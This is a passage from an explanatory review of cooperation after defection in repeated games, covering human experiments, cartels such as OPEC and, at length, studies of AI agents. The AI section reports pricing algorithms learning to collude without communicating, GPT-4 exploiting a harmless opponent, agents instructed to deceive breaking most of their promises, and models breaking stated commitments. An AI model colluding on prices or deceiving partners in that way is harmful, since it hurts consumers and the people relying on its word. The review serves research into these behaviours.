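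Anonymous information about the rest of the group made no clear difference, probably because subjects could not use it to single out a defector. When they could identify one another, they mainly withdrew cooperation from the person who had cheated them. They largely ignored what their current partner had done to others.

The option to impose a fine also helped limit the damage. In theory, a selfish player would never give up 5 points to fine a stranger, but cooperators did so in 58% of their encounters with defectors. In the next round, 75.5% of those who had imposed a fine cooperated, compared with 46.7% of those who had not. Some of this gap may exist because people who were already more cooperative were more likely to impose fines. But groups that had the option also cooperated more on average, which suggests that people who can punish an offender directly have less need to stop cooperating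 with everyone.

Cooperation was much rarer in large groups. When Camera and Casari put 14 people in a group and let each see only their own matches, average cooperation was 23.6%. These subjects played only one repeated game, so they had less chance to learn. But Dal Bó and Fréchette report that Duffy and Ochs found that cooperation fell towards the level of one-shot games in groups of 6 and 14, even after several games.

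The threat of contagion was only part of the reason people cooperated in groups of four. Camera, Casari and Bigoni later estimated that 34% of strategies were unconditional cooperation and another 34% were either grim trigger or tit-for-tat. People who cooperate unconditionally slow the spread of defection, but they also weaken the threat meant to prevent it.

### When the last round is known

If players know which round is last, backward induction predicts that they will defect from the start. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 subjects and ran a new one in which people played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds.

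With experience, most subjects adopted a *threshold strategy*. They cooperated until a round they had chosen in advance or until the other player defected, whichever came first, and then defected for the rest of the game. The best response to a partner who plans to defect in round 7 is to defect in round 6, so each player has a reason to defect first and cooperation should gradually unravel.

Cooperation broke down earlier as the subjects gained experience, but the change was slow. In the eight-round games, cooperation lasted about six rounds at first and four or five by the end of the experiment. In the version with the most favourable payoffs, cooperation in the first round rose to nearly 90% while cooperation in the final rounds fell. Simulations based on how the subjects learned suggest that some cooperation could persist even among very experienced players.

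Earlier researchers disagreed about whether experience makes people defect sooner or later. Embrey and colleagues explain that it does both. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperation and defection. As they learn to use threshold strategies, they make fewer early defections, which can hide that they are also planning to defect sooner.

Under a threshold strategy, the first defection ends cooperation for the rest of that game. But the same people usually cooperated again when they started a new game with someone else. So a breakdown between two players need not end cooperation in the population, even when everyone has seen it happen many times.

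### Threats and stubborn demands

Experiments on threats give some support to the reputation models. In a chain-store game experiment that Jung, Kagel and Levin reported in 1994, some monopolists had payoffs that made them prefer to fight. Experienced monopolists without those payoffs often fought early entrants too, as a player building a reputation for toughness would.

In a 2015 study of stubborn bargaining, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer added computer players that made a fixed demand and never accepted less. Human subjects copied these demands, as the theory predicts, but they made aggressive demands more often and had longer disputes than they would have in equilibrium. People can therefore exploit doubts about whether they will back down, but they may lose more in the resulting conflict than the models suggest.

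### Price wars and cheating in cartels

The evidence from firms involves much higher stakes but is harder to interpret, because researchers cannot choose when a firm cheats or see every instance of cheating. One of the best-known cases is the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railways that carried freight from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. In 1983 the economist Robert Porter estimated from weekly data for 1880 to 1886 that prices were 66% higher and shipments 33% lower when the cartel was cooperating than during its price wars.

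The railways returned to cooperation after price wars, so their conduct looks more like the temporary punishments in Green and Porter's model than like the grim trigger. But Porter inferred the price wars from prices and shipments. His estimates show that the cartel switched between two kinds of behaviour, but they do not show whether a firm's cheating or weak demand caused each switch.

Researchers have a record of what the firms in the sugar cartel said to one another. The Sugar Institute was an association of American cane sugar refiners that operated from the late 1920s until the Supreme Court ruled against its practices in 1936. It standardised business practices, rather than setting prices directly, so that members could more easily detect secret discounts.

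In a 2001 article, Genesove and Mullin examined detailed notes from meetings of the Sugar Institute, a cartel of American sugar refiners. Members used the meetings to decide whether someone had cheated and to explain actions that others might mistake for cheating. Some refiners did cheat, but the others retaliated only to a limited extent and the cartel continued. Discussion helped the refiners tell an isolated breach from a general breakdown. The railways in the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of the 1880s, would have found this harder to do from market data alone.

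Larger surveys also suggest that cheating is not the main reason cartels end. In a 2006 review, Levenstein and Suslow reported that cartels lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed much sooner and some survived for decades. Cheating destroyed some of them, but new competitors and the need to adapt the agreement to changing conditions were bigger problems.

Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow's 2011 study of international cartels found that cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand changed were less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheating were more likely to collapse for reasons other than antitrust enforcement. Retaliation may damage cartels, but firms may also retaliate most when an agreement is already failing.

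All of these studies are subject to selection bias. A cartel that fell apart after its first breach may have left few records, so historians are more likely to study those that survived some cheating. Researchers also know little about successful cartels that nobody discovered. And firms tend to cheat where they expect a mild response. If a threat of permanent punishment deters all cheating, nobody observes whether the other firms would have carried it out. So although researchers often find limited retaliation, they can't conclude from this that a harsher threat would have been a bluff.

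### OPEC in 1985 and 1986

The oil price collapse of 1986 shows how violations can accumulate before they end an arrangement. In the early 1980s, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) tried to support the price of oil by limiting its members' output. Several members exceeded their quotas, and Saudi Arabia, as the swing producer, cut its own output to offset the excess.

Saudi production fell from about 10 million barrels a day in 1980 to less than 3 million in the summer of 1985. The government then stopped absorbing the surplus, began selling oil on terms that guaranteed refiners a profit, and raised output. Crude oil fell from nearly $30 a barrel in late 1985 to around $10 in mid-1986.

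Saudi Arabia responded this way only after years of violations, not after the first one. Each time it cut output to make room for other members, it had less to lose from a price war. At 10 million barrels a day, it was producing close to its capacity and could not have made up for a large fall in price by selling more, but at 2.5 million it could double its sales and earn the same revenue even if the price halved. Its tolerance therefore changed the payoffs as well as the other members' expectations, until Saudi Arabia did better by abandoning the arrangement it had upheld.

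Cheating was one of several causes. Demand for oil had fallen since the price rises of the 1970s, and producers outside OPEC, including those in the North Sea, had increased their output. Saudi Arabia would have had to cut production even if every other member had kept to its quota. We therefore cannot tell from this history how many violations the arrangement could have survived in a stronger market.

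OPEC's members resumed cooperation within about a year of the collapse. In December 1986, they agreed on new production limits and a target price of $18 a barrel. This price was much lower than before, and Saudi Arabia was no longer willing to cut its own output to offset whatever the others overproduced.

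## Evidence from AI agents

AI agents can play the same games as people, and researchers have more control over them. A researcher can force an agent to defect at a chosen moment, put it in the same situation fifty times and often read the reasoning it wrote before it chose. Some of the agents in these experiments are learning algorithms, which start knowing nothing about the game and improve by trial and error. Others are large language models, trained on huge amounts of text, which read a description of the game and reply with a move.

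### A forced price cut

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues (2020) let simple learning algorithms set prices against each other in a simulated market. Nobody programmed the algorithms to collude, and they could not communicate, but after hundreds of thousands of practice rounds they usually charged more than competing firms would. To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. Its rival cut its own price in response, and over the next several periods both returned to roughly their earlier prices.

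A single defection therefore interrupted cooperation without ending it, much like the temporary price wars in Green and Porter's model. The algorithms had learned this pattern through long experience in one market. Language models usually play a game without having practiced it, so their response to a defection depends on what they learned in training and how the researcher describes the game.

### An opponent that defects once

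In an early test of a language model, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine (*Playing repeated games with large language models*, 2025). Each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other player got 0. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine.

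This looks like the grim trigger, but other evidence suggests that GPT-4 was at least partly taking advantage of a harmless opponent. The program kept cooperating whatever GPT-4 did, so GPT-4 earned 90 points by defecting, compared with 72 if it had gone back to cooperation. GPT-4 also defected from the start when the researchers told it in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. Against a copy of itself, it cooperated in all ten rounds.

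GPT-4 started cooperating again after a defection when the researchers told it that other players sometimes make mistakes. People are also more forgiving when a defection might be an accident.

### The rules that five models follow

*Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, January 2026) tested models more systematically, by describing the outcome of the previous round to each model and asking for its next move, 50 times for each possible outcome. The payoffs were the standard 5, 3, 1 and 0. All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation, but they responded differently once a player had defected.

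The last column of the table, calculated from these answers, shows what would happen if two copies of a model were cooperating, one defected by mistake, and neither made another mistake.

| Model | Cooperates after only the other defected | Cooperates after only it defected | Cooperates after both defected | Average rounds until both cooperate again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% | Never |
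| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 2% | 42% | 9.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | Never |
| GPT-5 | About 0% | 54% | About 100% | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 98% | 56% | 3.9 |

GPT-4o follows the grim trigger rule, and Claude Sonnet 4 follows a rule called Forgiver. After a single mistaken defection, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 would retaliate in alternating rounds, as two tit-for-tat players would. Any further mistake by either copy would end this cycle, whereas two copies of GPT-4o would have to make a mistake in the same round to end their mutual defection.

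Forgiver is also as weak a deterrent as win-stay, lose-shift, because a constant defector alternates between payoffs of 5 and 1 against either rule. Pal and colleagues calculated that Claude's rule is no longer a Nash equilibrium if the game has a 1% chance of ending after each round.

However, these rules could change with the prompt. The original prompt said only that the interaction would last "several rounds". When Pal and colleagues instead gave the probability that the game would end after each round, Llama 3.3 switched from its forgiving rule to the grim trigger, even when that probability was only 1%. Claude Sonnet 4 kept the same rule even when the probability was 50%, although a shorter expected future makes cooperation harder to sustain. When they described the last two rounds instead of only the last one, Claude also became less forgiving. It defected after a round of mutual cooperation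 if the other player had exploited it in the round before.

### Responses to defection in 25 models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026) reports on 25 models from seven developers. The models played against programmed strategies, and some also played against one another. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% of moves for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how four of the models responded to the other player's previous move across a set of cooperation games, and what they did in the last of ten rounds.

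| Model | Cooperates after the other cooperated | Cooperates after the other defected | Cooperates in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Below 2.7% |

Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders, comparing their play to the grim trigger, and classes the Claude models as closer to tit-for-tat. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated after only 0.3% of defections. But grim trigger and tit-for-tat both defect right after the other player defects. They differ only once the other player has gone back to cooperating, so a gap between 0.3% and 4.5% cannot be used to distinguish the strategies.

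The middle column also covers all opponents, including programs that always defected, and it makes sense to keep defecting against those. The figures are far below the 42% of people who did not retaliate against a first defection in one set of error-free experiments, but the human figure counts only first defections. Affonso's data therefore show that most cooperative models retaliate at once, but not how long a single defection would disrupt cooperation.

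One model, Llama 3.3 70B, responded in the opposite way. It cooperated after 22.2% of defections but only 14.3% of cooperative moves, so an opponent could gain by defecting against it. Three months earlier, Pal and colleagues had found that the same model reciprocated fairly reliably, using different prompts and testing only the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### When models defect first

Affonso told the models that each game would last ten rounds, so backward induction predicts that they would defect in every round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and in more than 54% of rounds up to the ninth, then always defected in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round and did so more than half the time in the last, when nobody could punish a defection. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but adds that they may not apply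 backward induction.

In a similar ten-round test by Pal and colleagues, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game and in no earlier round. The other four models cooperated in every round, although defecting in the last round would have earned them more whatever the other player did.

Among experienced human players, the first defection usually marks the end of cooperation. In May 2026, *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues) looked for this pattern in small language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Agents in groups of five played ten-round matches in pairs. Many defected early and then switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting, so the round of the first defection was a poorer guide to when cooperation had broken down than it is for experienced human players.

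Three of the small models were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. One of them, Qwen3-8B, often defected because it calculated the expected payoff from one round and left out the effect on later rounds.

Jung and colleagues then added a sentence reminding the model that the best move for one round may not give the highest total. In the group games, the reasoning model they tested with this reminder defected later and cooperated more. In a separate test against programmed opponents, the reminder widened the gap between Qwen3-8B's cooperation rates with generous and exploitative partners from 53 to 80 percentage points.

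Two models without this kind of reasoning had a different weakness. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated 28 percentage points more often after its opponent had exploited it than after mutual cooperation. A defection did not end cooperation with this model, but the model did nothing to deter its opponent from defecting again.

### Longer records of past play

An agent that can see more past rounds has better evidence about its partner, but it also sees old defections for longer. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this trade-off in seven models with publicly available weights. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round, and the researchers varied how many past rounds the copies could see.

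Researchers tested AI models in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game (players contribute to a shared benefit) and a trust game (one player invests and the other decides whether to share the return). Cooperation fell as the visible history grew longer in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

| Game and model | 2 rounds visible | 10 rounds visible | 80 rounds visible |
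|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public goods, GPT-OSS-120B | 75.4% | 23.1% | 4.0% |
| Trust game, Gemma 3 12B | 51.2% | 31.8% | 9.5% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma itself, only two of the seven models declined. The other five cooperated in nearly every round whenever they could see any history. Their records contained almost no defections, so these games do not test whether the models would have forgiven one.

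Liu and colleagues tested whether length or content caused the decline, since any long prompt might confuse a model. In the trust game, they kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models they tested, and it rose less when they left more of the real history in place. The record of defections therefore mattered more than the length of the prompt.

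It was reasonable for the models to respond to the real record. A partner who has cooperated 78 times deserves more trust than one who has often defected, and an agent that ignored the difference would be easy to exploit. But cooperation suffers when both agents treat old retaliation as new evidence of hostility. In mixed pairs in the trust game, agents that saw 80 rounds cooperated less than partners that saw only two. For Llama 4 Scout, the gap was 28 percentage points.

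Liu and colleagues also noticed that the models that kept cooperating wrote more about long-term consequences. To test whether such reasoning helped, they further trained one model, Mistral-7B, on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation in that game rose from 50.3% to 99.9%. Cooperation also rose in games outside the training, from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game and from 85.3% to 100% in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

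The researchers chose the examples for their reasoning, not the final move, but 98% ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned partly to cooperate whatever happens. Games between two copies of the same trained model cannot rule this out, since unconditional cooperators would score just as well. A test against an opponent that persistently defects would show whether the model cooperates unconditionally.

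### Mistakes and messages

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, November 2026) studied accidental defections. Pairs of agents based on Gemma 3 12B played 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing when the game would end. Each intended move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

One game without messages shows how cooperation can collapse.

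1. **Opening rounds.** Both agents cooperated.
2. **Round 6.** One agent defected on purpose to "probe the opponent's strategy", describing this as a calculated risk.
3. **The following rounds.** Each agent reacted to the other's latest move, but they were out of step. One returned to cooperation while the other retaliated, and then they changed places.
4. **Round 20.** Both had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again. They defected in every round until the end.

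The probe started the retaliation but may not have been enough to end cooperation by itself. At these error rates, about three accidental reversals would occur on average between rounds 6 and 20, and each could have restarted the retaliation or been mistaken for hostility. Even without a probe, the chance of at least one reversal in the first five rounds was 65%. This was also a single game, chosen as an illustration.

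Across many games, when agents with no special instructions could write to each other after each round, each agent's chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 9% to 22%. If two agents decided independently, the chance that both would return in the same round would rise from about 0.8% to 4.8%. Messages can raise that chance further by helping the agents choose the same round. In one game, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17, exchanged assurances, and returned to cooperation in round 18.

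The agents' messages were informative because ordinary agents nearly always kept their promises to cooperate. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues instructed other agents to deceive, those agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. In the two-player game, the victim could stop cooperating with the deceiver. In simulated evolution with messages, the deceivers died out.

The public goods game gave different results because the players could not exclude a deceiver from the shared benefit. One deceiver in a group with three cooperative agents earned 3.76 a round without messages and 7.13 with them, while its partners' earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38 each. Messages that help honest players recover from a mistake can therefore also help a persistent defector pass off exploitation as a mistake.

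How often agents keep their word also varies greatly between games. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports how often groups of agents broke their stated commitments over ten rounds. Agents based on a Llama model did so 98% of the time in a game about sharing a restaurant bill but only 10% of the time in one about a shared resource. In a public goods game, GPT agents broke 97% of their commitments in the first round and 5% in the last, so their early broken promises were a poor guide to what they would do later.

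### Apologies and compensation

An apology could make forgiveness safer if it distinguished players who intended to cooperate again from those who did not. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested this from August to October 2026, using some of the newest models in these experiments. The researchers told two copies of a model how the previous round had ended, for example that one of them had defected. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision and then chose its next move.

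The link between words and actions differed from model to model. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even after both players had cooperated. Mistral Large 3 apologised after the other player had exploited it, then kept defecting even when the other player cooperated.

In a second experiment, an agent could add compensation to its apology by taking on some of the other agent's penalty. After one side defected, apologies with compensation led to mutual cooperation between copies of GPT-5.5 and between copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not between copies of Claude or Mistral.

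GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved somewhat like players who accept a penance and return to cooperation. But the compensation only changed the penalties the agents saw before their next move and did not count towards a final score. The experiment also stopped after that move, so it shows whether the agents tried to restore cooperation but not whether cooperation lasted.

### Repetition, contracts and mediators

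Repetition is one way to make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with several others, using six models or model settings that included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers told every agent to maximise its own points. The table shows average payoffs over four games, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

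| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| A single round with no other arrangement | 0.07 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Changing partners, with each partner's own record visible | 0.32 |
| Changing partners, with their earlier partners' records visible too | 0.23 |
| A mediator | 0.70 |
| A contract | 0.80 |

Under mediation, agents may let a third party choose their moves according to a public plan. For example, the mediator might cooperate for both players if both use it. If only one does, it might defect for that player. A contract attaches payments to particular moves, so a defector might have to compensate the victim. The agents proposed the plans and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

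Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, mediation and contracts can all support full cooperation in equilibrium, so the differences in the table come from how the agents behaved. One plausible reason for the differences is that a mediator or contract responds to a defection automatically, so the victim does not have to decide whether to retaliate, how long to continue or whether the defection was a mistake. Binding programs that read each other's code have the same advantage. But the researchers assumed that players could trust the mediator and that someone would enforce the contract, and players who have to rely on repetition often lack both a trusted mediator and an enforcer.

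The average payoff under repetition also depended on which models were playing. When the researchers simulated a population in which users gradually switched to the models that earned more, it rose from 0.59 to 0.99 as models that cooperated poorly became rare. A single defection is therefore less dangerous when nearly all the agents are good at maintaining or restoring cooperation, but the simulation did not test such agents against a steady supply of poor cooperators.

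Cooperation was much lower when partners changed, even though agents could see their partners' records. Agents cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. Showing them more about earlier partners did not help, and Tewolde and colleagues suggest that it may have done more harm than good. The models seem much better at responding to a defection against themselves than at using what a partner did to others.

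### What reaching an equilibrium guarantees

Some theoretical results suggest that reasoning agents will settle into stable behaviour without special training. Kang proved that such agents will eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium if each one considers the other's actual strategy possible from the start, learns from what it sees and comes to choose a response that is nearly the best over the whole future.

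This guarantee does not determine which equilibrium the agents will reach, and permanent mutual defection is one possibility. It also covers only the course of play that occurs. If nobody ever defects, the agents may have false beliefs about what would follow a defection, and the threat that supports their cooperation may be one that nobody would carry out. If somebody does defect, play should eventually settle again, possibly into permanent mutual defection.

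In Kang's experiments, two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B played the Prisoner's Dilemma for at least 200 rounds, choosing their moves by one of three methods. Near the end, play under all three methods matched an equilibrium 100% of the time. Both mutual cooperation and mutual defection counted as equilibria, so this result does not show that the copies cooperated.

Kang then described a cooperative rule to the agents and told each to expect the other to follow it. Under this rule, a victim retaliates for three rounds, the offender accepts this, and both then cooperate again. Agents that simply chose a move never cooperated with each other near the end of the game, and neither did agents that predicted the other's next move and responded to it. In a third method, each agent inferred the other's whole strategy and simulated how the game would continue. These agents cooperated with each other 99.5%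 of the time, or 72.7% when they had to learn the payoffs from noisy results.

So the model could sustain cooperation when its method made it look far enough ahead and it had reason to trust its partner. The scores measure cooperation late in the game, not how well the agents would have carried out the three-round punishment.

### How far the results carry over

Small changes in wording can affect cooperation more than differences between models do. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (October 2026) had copies of GPT-5.2 play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs. Both agents received a description of the same strategic character. Changing only the format of that description reduced cooperation from 98.2% to 23.0%. Such format changes shifted cooperation by at most 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and at most 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

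These effects can be larger when a model plays a copy of itself. For GPT-5.2, the same change of format altered cooperation by an average of 27 percentage points against programmed opponents, but by 75 points when two copies played each other. This is probably because each copy responds to the other's defections, so a slightly greater readiness to defect can grow into a long conflict. For DeepSeek-V3.2, however, the effect was smaller against a copy of itself than against programmed opponents.

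Instructions about goals also affect how agents play. When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points" to their prompt, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to almost always defecting. Tewolde and colleagues gave their agents a similar goal, while Liu and colleagues told theirs to aim for a high total over the long run. These differences make it unsafe to compare cooperation rates across the experiments.

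Several of the most detailed experiments also used small models. Liu and colleagues found that in the Prisoner's Dilemma with 80 rounds visible, a 20-billion-parameter model cooperated 20.6% of the time, while a 120-billion-parameter model from the same developer cooperated 100% of the time. The collapse in the silent game may therefore be weak evidence of how more capable models would behave.

The stakes are also artificial, since the agents play for points they cannot use. Often their only task is to choose between two letters, whereas an agent negotiating for a company might have to consider contracts, customers and its employer's instructions before retaliating. The games are also familiar from textbooks, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models do best in the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because their training data contain so much about it.

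An agent's behaviour can change sharply from one model version to the next. In Affonso's tests, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over several generations of Google's Flash models. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Affonso ran the most capable models only once against each programmed opponent in each game, so the estimates for individual models are rough. A company that replaces a model with its successor could unintentionally change how its agent responds to a defection.
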